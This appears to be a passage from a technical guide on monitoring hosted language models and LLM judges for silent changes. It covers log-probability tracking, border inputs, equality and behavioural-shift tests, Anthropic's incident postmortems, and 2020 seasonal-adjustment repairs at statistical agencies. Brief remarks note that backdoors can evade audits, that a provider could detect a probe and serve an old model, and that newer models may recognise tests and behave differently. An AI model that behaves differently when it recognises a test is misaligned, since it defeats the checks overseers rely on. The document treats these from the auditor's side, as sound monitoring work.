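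*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced the other competing method, which compares the text of two samples of answers. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, it counts the positions where the tokens match. If answers match less often between the two samples than within each sample, the test reports a difference. With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as watermarking and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers significantly different from those of the weights Meta had published.

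The table shows the TinyChange results. AUC is the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen comparison with a change higher than a randomly chosen one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The cost is for hourly monitoring at the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The last column gives the smallest share of weights whose removal the method detected with an AUC of at least 0.9.

| Method | Average AUC | Cost per year | Smallest share of weights removed |
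|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 | 1/1,024 or less |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 | 1/16 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 | 1/2 |

Log-probability tracking and the algebra questions have overlapping 95% intervals for average AUC, so their difference in cost is clearer than their difference in overall accuracy. Model equality testing probably did worse here than in its original study because many of the changes tested here are much smaller. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that alters the weights far less than ordinary fine-tuning does.

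### Monitoring 189 services for four months

Chauvin and colleagues then sent "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints from ten providers. An endpoint is the address at which a provider serves a particular model. Every hour, the monitor calculated S from two adjacent windows of 24 responses. Since each window covered a full day, any daily cycle affected both about equally. The monitor reported a change when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

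This rule is far stricter than the tests on TinyChange. An S of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so the monitor would have missed many smaller changes. It still reported 37 changes, on 29 endpoints from seven providers. The overall rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, ranging by provider from zero at OpenAI to 2.2 at Fireworks. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with freely available weights, which users might expect to stay the same, but most of the monitored endpoints served such models.

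Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 were real. Chauvin and colleagues had written to some providers in June and July 2025 about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without confirmed dates, the researchers can't calculate a false-alarm rate for live services or tell how many changes they missed.

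The method also depends on the provider's cooperation. Only 23% of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token requests there. A provider could also recognise the repeated "x" and answer it with an old version of the model.

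### Services that reveal no log-probabilities

For services that return only text, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses "border inputs", prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost equally likely. At temperature zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time, even after a slight change in its weights. With a border input, the first token varies between the two, and a slight change can make the model always give the same one. The paper proves that as the temperature approaches zero, small changes become almost impossible to detect with ordinary prompts and extremely easy to detect with border inputs.

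Exact ties should be very rare, but limited numerical precision and random variation in the hardware make them common enough to find. The method sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer as border inputs. It then samples each border input 50 times to record how often each token appears. Each later check samples five border inputs three times each and measures how far the frequencies have moved. A single border input would not be enough, because three answers from an unbroken two-way tie all match 25% of the time.

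On a larger version of TinyChange with nine models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. Model equality testing, adapted to run at temperature zero, cost $67 a year and reached 0.88. Log-probability tracking still did slightly better where it was available. The researchers found border inputs on more than three quarters of 131 commercial endpoints. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token was not visible.

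The researchers also monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. They counted a change only if the endpoint had stayed close to its reference for at least four days and then away from it for at least four more. This rule excludes brief disturbances but delays detection by four days. Unlike the earlier study, this one had outside confirmation for one change. The provider Together AI recorded in its public changelog that on January 29 it redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Two other changes, on endpoints serving a DeepSeek model, may have had a similar cause.

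### A test with a tolerance for small changes

None of these methods measures whether the model's behaviour got better or worse. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, start from a score for the behaviour that matters, such as how toxic an answer is. They send each prompt to both the baseline model and the current one, and score both answers from 0 to 1. The evidence takes the form of winnings from bets, as with e-detectors, but the bettor stakes one imaginary dollar at the start and nothing more. After each prompt, the total W changes according to

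W_t = W_{t−1} × (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) ÷ e^ε,

where b is the score of the baseline model's answer and b′ the score of the current model's. The function φ is a small neural network trained on earlier scores to make the winnings grow as fast as possible. If the two models behave alike, φ(b) and φ(b′) are equal on average and the bets don't pay.

The tolerance, ε, is the largest difference in behaviour that the auditor is willing to ignore. The test measures this difference as the largest gap between the averages of φ(b) and φ(b′) that any allowed network could produce. Dividing by e^ε reduces the return on every bet, so the bettor can make money in the long run only if the difference exceeds ε. With ε = 0.0038, the reduction is about 0.4% per prompt. After 1,000 prompts, the bets must have multiplied the dollar by 45 before this reduction to break even. The test raises an alarm when W reaches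 20. If the true difference is within the tolerance, the chance of an alarm is at most 5%, however long the test runs.

Richter and colleagues first tested for changes in toxicity, with the tolerance set to zero. They used fine-tuning to remove the safety training from Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral models, saving ten versions of each along the way. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama in almost 80% of runs. When both sets of answers came from the same model, it raised a false alarm in fewer than 5% of runs.

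They then trained Llama 3 on five groups of unrelated tasks, such as mathematics or translation, and all five versions became more toxic. They chose a strict tolerance of 0.0038, which is how much the original model's toxicity scores changed when they altered only its sampling settings. At tolerances this low, the test detected all five versions in every run. As the tolerance approached a version's true difference from the original, the test detected that version less often, as intended.

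For translation from English into Spanish and French, they set the tolerance at the difference that adding a few worked examples to the prompt made to Llama 3. The examples raised its average score on a standard measure of translation quality from 0.168 to 0.177. Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, scored 0.297. When Aya replaced Llama 3, the test raised an alarm after only 100 prompts in nearly all of 32 runs. The switch improved quality, so an alarm from this test doesn't necessarily mean that something went wrong.

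The test needs a reliable score for the behaviour, which is hard to define for something like deception. It can also miss a change confined to rare inputs, such as a backdoor that makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a secret phrase. The test also needs answers from the baseline model, so a company that rents its model from a provider should collect plenty of answers before the provider retires that model.

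### Whether anything changed, and whether it matters

Log-probability tracking and border inputs show whether anything changed. The behavioural shift test shows whether a chosen behaviour changed by more than a chosen amount. Model equality testing can do either, depending on how it compares two answers. If it counts matching tokens, a change in wording is enough to trigger it. Gao and colleagues point out that it could instead compare only whether the answers are correct, and would then respond only to a change in accuracy.

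A test designed to detect any change can correctly report one that requires no action. In December 2025, the monitor described in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) raised an alarm about a model served by the provider Parasail. Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that the company had switched to another hardware supplier. One of the 37 changes in the log-probability study seems even less important, because the probabilities stayed the same and only the text attached to the tokens changed. A superficial edit to the software that converts tokens to text probably caused this.

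In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show that adding a system prompt can make model equality testing report a difference even when the model's weights are unchanged. They tested five models, each with three system prompts: a single space, a short sentence and a longer customer-service text. Model equality testing reported a difference in 10 of the 15 cases, including three of the five with only a space. An auditor who took these ten results as proof that the provider had swapped the model would have been wrong each time. A second test, of which tool the model chose from several that could do the same job, such as different email services, reported a difference in only one case. But a model that still chooses the same tools may have changed in other ways, so the tool-choice test is better only if the choice of tools is what matters.

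As Chauvin and colleagues suggest, the company can use a cheap test, such as hourly log-probability tracking, to decide when to run a more expensive behavioural test. At the average rate in their study, this would lead to about one behavioural test a year. The company should also run the behavioural test on a regular schedule through the finished product, because testing the API alone can't detect changes to the product. To decide how much change in the scores to tolerate, it could measure how much they change after a harmless edit to its system prompt.

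This arrangement works only if the service is otherwise stable. In November 2025, almost every check that Leshin and colleagues ran on the provider DeepInfra triggered an alarm, while checks on the same model served by its developer, Moonshot, triggered none. A DeepInfra customer would have learned little from another alarm and needed a test that tolerates small differences to find out whether the changes mattered.

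## Finding out whether the model, its users or the measurement changed

If the company confirms that the rise from 2.0% to 2.6% is more than noise, it still has to find out whether the assistant, its users or the judge changed. The table lists five checks and, for each, a result that would rule out a possible cause.

| Check | Possible result | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Read the release and logging records | The number of stored conversations matches the number served | Missing or duplicated records |
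| Rescore archived conversations with the old and new judge | Both judges flag the same baseline conversations | A change in how the judge scores the old kinds of case |
| Replay old prompts | The judge flags 2.0% of the current assistant's answers | A change in how the assistant handles the old requests |
| Compare rates within types of use | The rate within each type is the same as before | A general change in the assistant or the judge |
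| Consult a series that the suspected cause could not affect | That series rose by as much | The suspected cause as the main explanation |

The company should rescore before it replays, because it needs a judge to score the replayed answers, and a stricter judge would make an unchanged assistant look worse.

### Release and logging records

The company first lists everything that changed near the estimated break date, including model versions, system prompts, tools, the judge's prompt, the rule that selects conversations and the logging software. With an autocorrelation of 0.5, the break date was uncertain by 36 days in either direction, so the list has to cover more than two months. Several changes will probably fall in a period that long, so a change with a matching date is only a possible cause. Even if the list is empty, the model may have changed, because a provider can change a rented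 model without telling anyone.

The company can check its logging by comparing the number of stored conversations with a count from another system, such as the provider's bill. It should also check that the log still records the same things. For example, a member of the Claude Code team posting as bcherny explained, in reply to a user's analysis of the product, that one setting hid the model's reasoning from the interface without changing the reasoning itself. Anyone who measured reasoning from the interface would have recorded a false drop.

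### Rescoring archived conversations

The company samples conversations from the baseline period and from recent weeks, and has both judges score both samples. The table shows the flag rates the company would find in three cases.

| What changed | Baseline sample, old judge | Baseline sample, new judge | Recent sample, old judge | Recent sample, new judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the judge | 2.0% | 2.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
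| Only the conversations | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Both, equally | 2.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |

If the provider has retired the old judge, the company can still score the baseline sample with the new judge and compare the results with the stored scores. This works only if the company kept the conversations as well as the scores.

Because both judges score the same conversations, differences between conversations cancel out. The company can measure the judges' remaining randomness with a null test, by scoring one sample twice with the same judge. Suppose the second pass adds flags to 0.5% of conversations and removes them from another 0.5%. In 5,000 conversations, the net change would then have a standard deviation of about 7 flags. A real rise in the judge's flag rate from 2.0% to 2.6% would add about 30 flags, so 5,000 conversations are enough to detect it.

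Changing the model that grades outputs can shift scores a lot. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade student essays and compared five pairs of older and newer versions. Each update moved the average grade by 19 to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. A school that switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen its average grade fall by 133 points even if the essays were just as good. Calibrating each version against 100 human-scored essays removed this false decline on average, with an error of at most 13 points in 95% of simulated cases.

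Sunkavalli also tested how many essays a school would need to rescore to notice a change of version. For four of the five shifts, rescoring 20 essays gave at least an 86% chance of detection, while the 19-point shift needed about 100. The company needs far more conversations because a yes-or-no flag that is rarely "yes" carries much less information than a grade. During the study, the provider withdrew one of the 12 judges, so a team can't count on having the old judge for comparison.

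*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) rescored old model outputs with the then-current version of Perspective API, a service that rates how toxic a text is. The new scores changed the ranking of models in HELM, a public benchmark, even though the outputs were the same.

A judge's average score can hide important changes in how it scores. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave the same machine-learning research proposals to older and newer versions of three judges with freely available weights. The new version of Qwen was more lenient throughout, by about 0.3 standard deviations. The new version of Gemma was stricter with weak proposals and more lenient with strong ones. The new version of Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments were still specific to each proposal.

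Zhang and Yang recommend calibrating the new judge against the old one if all scores moved by a similar amount. If the order of the items changed, no adjustment to the old scores can recover the new order, so they recommend rescoring the items or keeping the old judge. They advise against using a judge that gives nearly everything the same score.

One proposed test uses about 200 judge calls on a fixed set of items to identify the problem in advance. Its thresholds were chosen after some of the data had been seen, but they were then applied unchanged to two further pairs of judges and gave diagnoses that fitted the scores. The fixed set is less reliable for measuring the size of a shift. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the fixed set, but 0.73 stricter on a larger pool of proposals.

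The company's judge either flags a conversation or doesn't, so the equivalent of a changed order is a new judge that flags 2.0% of the baseline sample, as the old one did, but flags different conversations. The company should therefore compare the two judges' verdicts on each conversation as well as their overall flag rates.

Li's design checks the judge continuously. People label 200 fixed items once, and the current judge rescores one of them for every five live items. A betting procedure similar to an e-detector tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels. A change in the product can't affect the fixed items, so a change in the gap is evidence that the judge has changed. If the fixed items and the live scores both trigger alarms within a set window, the design attributes both to the judge, because the live scores are no longer reliable evidence about the product.

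Li tested this by giving a judge a stricter scoring prompt partway through streams of 1,200 items. With a window of 300 items, the rule correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs and wrongly attributed it to the product in the other ten. The method can be misleading when there are too few fixed items. One test simulated a judge change with 50 fixed items, rescoring one for every 20 live items. In 48 of the 60 runs in which only the judge had changed, the rule attributed the change to the product because the alarm from the live scores came first.

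In 60 of the 120 runs, the product had also got worse. The rule can identify only one cause, and in 53 of those 60 runs it identified the judge. A company that gets this result should repair the judge and then test the product again.

Comparing two judges can't reveal a mistake that both make. If new kinds of conversation have made an unchanged judge less accurate, as *PromptOps* describes, both judges may wrongly flag the same recent conversations. People need to label some recent conversations to detect these shared mistakes.

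### Replaying old prompts

To test the assistant, the company sends it requests saved from the baseline period and has the same judge score the old and new answers. Unlike fixed test prompts, these requests are a sample of what customers asked. If the judge again flags 2.0% of the answers, the assistant probably handles those requests as before, and the rise must come from new requests or from the measurement. If the judge flags 2.6% of the new answers, the assistant has changed, and the cause could be the model, the system prompt, a tool or the information it looks up.

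A replay needs a large sample. If about 2% of answers are flagged, the company may need almost 10,000 requests, or five days of traffic, according to the earlier calculation. Long conversations are also hard to replay, because a customer's second message responds to the assistant's first answer. The company can either replay only opening messages or supply the stored conversation up to the last request. Results from successive models are also becoming harder to compare, because newer models are better at recognizing tests and may behave differently in a replay than with customers.

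A 2023 dispute showed how much the result can depend on the choice of questions and the scoring. In the first version of their study, Chen and colleagues reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. But all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering "yes" and zero by always answering "no".

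Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tested the March and June versions of GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers. The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that the two versions were equally bad at telling primes from composites, and that the model's behaviour had changed but its capability might not have. Kapoor suggested to Scientific American that further training on more composite numbers might have changed the model's default answer.

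Narayanan and Kapoor also objected to the coding test. Chen and colleagues counted a program as a success only if it ran exactly as GPT-4 returned it, and GPT-4's success rate fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had begun adding formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. The test therefore couldn't show whether the code itself had got worse.

Chen and colleagues revised the study, citing Narayanan and Kapoor's article. With composite numbers included, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, the smaller drop described earlier. When they removed the text around the code, the June version wrote better programs than the earlier one, with a success rate of 70% compared with 52%. They still considered the formatting a problem because it can break software that expects only code.

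The two sides still disagree about the March version. A model that almost always guessed "prime" could not have reached 84% on an even mix of primes and composites. The choice of composites may explain the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues' examples include 4,323, which is divisible by 3 and therefore much easier to recognise as composite.

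The revised study also contains evidence of change that doesn't depend on prime numbers. GPT-3.5 gave different answers to 27% of opinion-poll questions in June than in March. When Chen and colleagues ran each version twice as a null test, the March version's answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions and the June version's on 7.0%. Both figures are well below 27%, so the behaviour had clearly changed. James Zou, one of the study's authors, told Scientific American that it was "very difficult to say, in general" whether it had got worse.

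### Comparing rates within types of use

A change in the mix of conversation topics can raise the flag rate by itself, as with the medical customers described earlier. Suppose all conversations are about either coding or health, and health conversations become more common.

| Type of use | Share before | Flag rate before | Share now | Flag rate now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 67% | 1.0% | 47% | 1.0% |
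| Health | 33% | 4.0% | 53% | 4.0% |
| All conversations | 100% | 2.0% | 100% | 2.6% |

The overall rate is the sum of each type's share multiplied by its flag rate. Before the change, it is 0.67 × 1% + 0.33 × 4%, or 2.0%. Afterwards, it is 0.47 × 1% + 0.53 × 4%, or 2.6%, so the change in mix explains the whole rise.

If both the mix and the rates have changed, the company can estimate how much each contributed by applying the current rates to the old shares:

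standardised rate = sum over types of (baseline share × current flag rate).

Suppose health's share rises only to 43%, but its flag rate rises from 4.0% to 4.7%. The overall rate is again 2.6%. The standardised rate is 0.67 × 1% + 0.33 × 4.7%, or 2.2%, so about 0.2 points of the rise come from the higher rate for health and 0.4 from the change in mix. If the company used the new shares as its standard, the higher rate and the change in mix would each account for about 0.3 points. Both calculations are valid, so the company should choose one and keep to it.

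A change in the mix can also hide a real deterioration. If health's share fell to 20% while the flag rate rose to 1.2% for coding and 5.2% for health, the overall rate would stay at 2.0%. Monitoring only the overall rate would raise no alarm, so the company should routinely compare rates within each type.

Each type has fewer conversations than the total, so its flag rate is less certain. With 60 days of data before the change and 30 after, the 95% interval for the change in the flag rate of health conversations would be about ±0.3 points if conversations were independent, and wider if those on the same day are correlated. The company also needs to use the same classifier to sort conversations from both periods, because a new one could move conversations between types.

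The requests within a type can change too. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, estimating the value of each task from similar freelance jobs. The value of the typical task rose by about 25% on average, with increases in almost every kind of work. If more valuable tasks are also harder, the failure rate within each kind of work could rise even if the model stayed the same. Dividing requests into narrower types helps, but it leaves fewer conversations in each.

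The inputs to hospital models changed greatly in 2020. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) studied a system that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The study aligned the data by the week of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

| Weeks from first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
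|---|---|---|---|
| 3 before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Same week | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The share of patients with an alert more than doubled between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after. Daily alerts rose by 43% even though the number of patients fell by 35%. Wong and colleagues say the share rose because hospitals cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average.

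The absence of healthier patients can explain only part of the increase. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would be a share of 14%, not 21%. The additional 410 alerts a day must have come from sicker patients or from a change in how the system scored them. The share of patients with an alert started to rise in the first week after the first case, before the number of alerts did.

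The University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, after nurses reported getting too many. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their figures don't show how many of the extra alerts were correct. They note that even correct alerts may have been less useful than before, because hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis.

### Comparison series and overlapping faults

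The last check uses a series that the suspected cause could not have affected. If the company suspects the assistant's model, it can look at a second assistant that runs on a different model but uses the same judge. Suppose the second assistant's flag rate rose from 1.5% to 1.6% over the same period. Subtracting that 0.1-point rise from the first assistant's 0.6-point rise gives an estimated effect of 0.5 percentage points for the model. If the second assistant's rate had also risen by 0.6 points, the judge or some other shared cause would be a better explanation.

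To test the judge, the company needs a series that doesn't depend on it, such as customer complaints or a weekly sample labeled by people. This comparison series has its own noise, and it's useful only if other influences, such as holidays, affect both series about equally.

Two accounts by Anthropic show why these comparisons matter and how several faults at once can confuse a diagnosis. *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers August and September 2025, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) covers the three product changes of March and April 2026.

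| Fault | Began | Anthropic's fix | What it affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | From September 4 | 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Random wrong characters in answers | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
| Error in choosing the next token | August 25–26, 2025 | September 4–12 | Haiku 3.5, and possibly some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |
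| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | Claude Code users who kept the default |
| Earlier reasoning repeatedly deleted | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| Instruction to write less | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | Coding quality in Claude Code |

Anthropic reported the share of traffic affected only for the first fault, which sent at least one message from about 30% of Claude Code users to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so some users had repeated problems while others had none. Comparing users could reveal a pattern like this, which an overall average would hide.

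The first fault also shows how the estimated break date can be wrong. The fault began on August 5, but on August 29 a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Suppose the company's assistant had the same fault, and the judge flagged a quarter of the affected conversations. With 0.8% of conversations affected, the flag rate would rise from 2.0% to about 2.2%, which is hard to distinguish from noise. With 16% affected, it would reach 5.7%. A test for a single break would probably pick the end of August, more than three weeks after the fault began. The company might then undo the traffic change and leave the original fault in place.

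Complaints about Claude spiked on August 29, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with a change that looked routine. By then, two other faults were causing different symptoms in different models, and the reports did not point to a single cause. Of three faults in 2026, the first two overlapped from March 26 to April 7, and the third began six days after the second ended. Anthropic wrote that their combined effect looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation".

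Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems for different reasons each time. In 2025, the evaluations were too noisy, and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so the results did not reflect what users experienced. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. In 2026, an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the deletion bug in most sessions, so Anthropic did not catch it even when testing public versions. The instruction to write less passed several weeks of tests. Anthropic found the problem only later, when it removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

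User reports prompted both investigations, although Anthropic at first found them hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. In 2025, the reports became more frequent and persistent towards the end of August. In 2026, the most useful reports included specific examples that engineers could reproduce.

Comparison series were available in both cases. In 2025, customers could also use Claude through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Two of the three faults did not affect these services, and the first affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Vertex AI. A team that saw the same model get worse on Anthropic's own service but not on the others could have ruled out a change in the model's weights. In 2026, the API was unaffected, which pointed to a fault in the product around the model.

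## What statistical agencies did when seasonal patterns broke in 2020

Even when the company knows why its flag rate rose, it has to decide what to do with the baseline. Government statisticians faced a similar decision in spring 2020, when lockdowns disrupted thousands of economic series within weeks. Their baselines included seasonal patterns estimated from earlier years, and they had to keep publishing figures before anyone knew whether those patterns would return.

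### How agencies estimate seasonal factors

US construction sheds jobs every winter. Between December 2018 and January 2019 it lost 242,000, but the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported a seasonally adjusted gain of 50,000, because the loss was smaller than usual for January. In simplified form, an agency estimates multiplicative factors for a monthly series like this:

1. Estimate the trend with a moving average over about a year, so that seasonal highs and lows cancel out.
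2. Divide each month's figure by the trend. An April 10% above the trend gives a ratio of 1.10.
3. Average the ratios for the same month across neighbouring years.
4. Scale the twelve averages so that their mean is 1. These are the seasonal factors.
5. Divide each original figure by its factor to get the seasonally adjusted figure.

For additive factors, the agency subtracts in steps 2 and 5 instead of dividing, and the factors average zero.

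An agency can calculate seasonal factors once a year and project them ahead, or re-estimate them with every new observation, a method called concurrent adjustment. Concurrent adjustment picks up gradual changes sooner, such as schools closing for the summer a little earlier each year. But it can also treat an unusual event as a change in the seasonal pattern, as BLS explained in December 2020.

### How a crisis month leaks into other years

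Suppose April is 10% above the trend in four years and 50% below it in a fifth because of a crisis. April's average ratio to the trend is then 0.98 instead of 1.10. Scaling the twelve monthly factors to average 1 raises April's factor to 0.99, but a normal April the next year would still look 11% above the trend after adjustment. The scaling also raises the other eleven factors, so those months would look about 1% too low.

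After the 2008–09 recession, distorted seasonal factors helped make US growth seem strong in spring and then fade later in the year, according to Liberty Street Economics (2021), a research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The 2020 recession was far larger, and without special treatment it would have dominated the estimated factors.

Agencies usually protect the seasonal factors by adding a regression variable for the crisis month before step 1. The variable absorbs the unusual part of that month's figure, and the program calculates the factors without it. The program then puts the unusual part back, so the published series still shows the crisis.

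This protection was not enough for the BLS payroll survey, in which employers report how many people they employ. Employment normally rises in March. BLS's *The challenges of seasonal adjustment for the Current Employment Statistics survey* compares three estimates of the seasonal part of that rise for March 2019, a year before the pandemic.

| Method | Seasonal rise, March 2019 | Adjusted job growth, March 2019 |
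|---|---|---|
| As published before the 2020 review | 528,000 | 147,000 |
| Data to October 2020, outlier detection only | 442,000 | 233,000 |
| Separate run on pre-pandemic data | 507,000 | 168,000 |

With outlier detection alone, job losses in 2020 would have raised the estimate of job growth in March 2019 by more than half. BLS therefore ran the seasonal adjustment twice. It used the results from pre-pandemic data for the months through February 2020, and the results from all ten years of data for March 2020 onward.

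A drawback of joining the two runs is that the adjusted change for March 2020 compares a February figure from one run with a March figure from the other. The result was a loss of 1,683,000 jobs, compared with 1,487,000 if BLS had used the second run for both months.

### Eurostat's guidance of 26 March 2020

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, issued its guidance before most national offices had crisis data to adjust. It advised them to label the crisis month an additive outlier at first and reconsider the label later. It also told them not to treat the month as seasonal, since that would imply a similar outbreak at the same time every year.

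Statisticians who treat a shock as an additive outlier assume that the underlying trend has not changed, while those who treat it as a level shift assume that it has. The choice affects the seasonally adjusted series less than the trend estimate, because the adjusted series includes both the trend and the irregular movements, so the crisis stays visible either way. But changing the classification can cause revisions and alter when a downturn appears to begin.

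The guidance left offices some freedom:

- Eurostat recommended choosing outliers with both statistical tests and economic information. It considered automatic detection, based on tests alone, acceptable.
- An office that expected a lasting effect could use a level shift from the start.
- An office could stop re-estimating its factors and apply projected ones.
- Eurostat advised against assigning the crisis to the seasonal or calendar component, though it allowed that this might make sense for a series with no expected impact.

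Eurostat also suggested forecasting each series from pre-crisis data and using the gap between the forecast and the actual figure to help choose the type of outlier. It expected some series to eventually need more complicated shapes than a step or a fading shock. It told offices to warn users that the first adjusted figures might change significantly for many quarters.

### When a seasonal percentage no longer fits

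Seasonal factors estimated without crisis data can still be unsuitable for adjusting that data. Suppose weekly unemployment claims have an underlying level of 220,000, and the seasonal factor for one week of the year is 0.90. The agency expects 198,000 claims that week, a seasonal dip of 22,000, and divides by 0.90 to recover the underlying 220,000.

Suppose a lockdown raises the underlying level to 3 million. The same factor of 0.90 implies a seasonal dip of 300,000. If seasonal influences still lower claims by only 22,000, the agency receives 2,978,000 claims. Dividing by 0.90 gives about 3,309,000, which is 309,000 too high. An additive adjustment, which adds back 22,000, gives the correct 3 million.

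Actual US claims had the same problem. *Understanding Unemployment Insurance Claims* gives 6,015,821 unadjusted claims for the week ending March 28, 2020, while the official adjusted figure was 6,867,000, about 851,000 higher. The average adjustment in 2019 was 31,000, according to *How Statistical Methods Have Destroyed 3.7 Million Jobs*, an analysis by the investment adviser NISA. An earlier Liberty Street Economics post found that adjustment raised the total for five weeks in March and April 2020 from 24 million to 26 million.

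Multiplicative seasonal factors could also reverse the direction of a change. According to NISA, actual claims fell by 306,000 over three weeks in July 2020, while seasonally adjusted claims rose by 126,000.

Whether seasonal factors should be percentages or fixed amounts depends on why the level changed. If unemployment claims had risen because the workforce had grown, seasonal layoffs would probably have grown with it, and percentages would still have worked. Lockdown layoffs had little to do with the time of year, so fixed (additive) factors suited them better. But additive factors can produce impossible negative figures when a series falls close to zero, and Eurostat advised statistical offices to consider changing the method in that case.

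### What the US Bureau of Labor Statistics did

BLS used different repairs for different surveys, partly because it calculated their factors in different ways.

| Statistics | How BLS calculated the factors | What it did in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices, producer prices and employment costs | Projected once a year | Kept the factors calculated at the start of the year |
| Payroll survey | Re-estimated each month | Excluded outliers from the factors |
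| Household survey | Re-estimated each month | Added outliers and switched most series to additive factors |
| Job openings and labour turnover | Re-estimated each month | Switched most series to additive factors |
| Local area unemployment | Re-estimated each month | Added level shifts over several months |
| Weekly unemployment claims | Projected once a year | Supplied additive factors, used from September |

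BLS notes that excluding the latest months as outliers makes concurrent seasonal adjustment behave more like projection, because the new data no longer affect the seasonal factors.

The payroll survey also relied on a fairly stable relationship between businesses opening and closing. BLS can't count jobs at new businesses as they open, so it estimates them with a model based on that relationship. BLS's *Frequently asked questions* (2020) explains that the relationship no longer held in April. BLS changed the model to use more recent information, including some of the closures that employers reported.

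The household survey, which measures unemployment, needed the broadest change. BLS normally chooses between additive and multiplicative seasonal factors at its annual review. In April, it found significant outliers in the vast majority of the survey's series and made all of those series additive immediately. It announced the change on May 8 with the April figures.

*Time Series Responses to the COVID-19 Pandemic at BLS* (Monsell, 2021) describes a simulation that supports this decision. The simulation raised US unemployment by about 20 million from March 2019 onward. Multiplicative adjustments then moved the figures by 1 to 2 million, compared with a median of 400,000 over the previous ten years.

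Each month, BLS tested the newest value in each household series and added an additive outlier if its t-statistic (the estimated effect divided by its standard error) was above 2 in either direction. With 163 series, about seven a month would exceed that threshold by chance even in normal times. These false positives mattered little in April 2020, when most series really had changed. Early in 2021, as restrictions eased, BLS raised the threshold to 3.32 to avoid flagging too many values. About one series every seven months would exceed the higher threshold by chance.

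BLS used only additive outliers for these monthly checks and considered level shifts and transitory changes at the annual review. The first review changed the headline figures little, according to BLS's *Revisions to seasonally adjusted national household survey labor force series* (2021). The review changed the unemployment rate for three months of 2020 by 0.1 percentage points each, including a revision to April's rate from 14.7% to 14.8%.

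Small revisions show that the seasonal adjustment was stable, but the survey could still have measured unemployment incorrectly. Its response rate fell from 83% before the pandemic to 70% in April. BLS also believed that interviewers had recorded some workers as employed but absent instead of unemployed on temporary layoff, an error that no choice of seasonal factors could correct.

### Why weekly claims changed only in September

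The weekly claims figures kept their multiplicative factors for almost four months after the household survey switched. BLS calculates these factors, but another part of the Labor Department, the Employment and Training Administration, publishes the figures.

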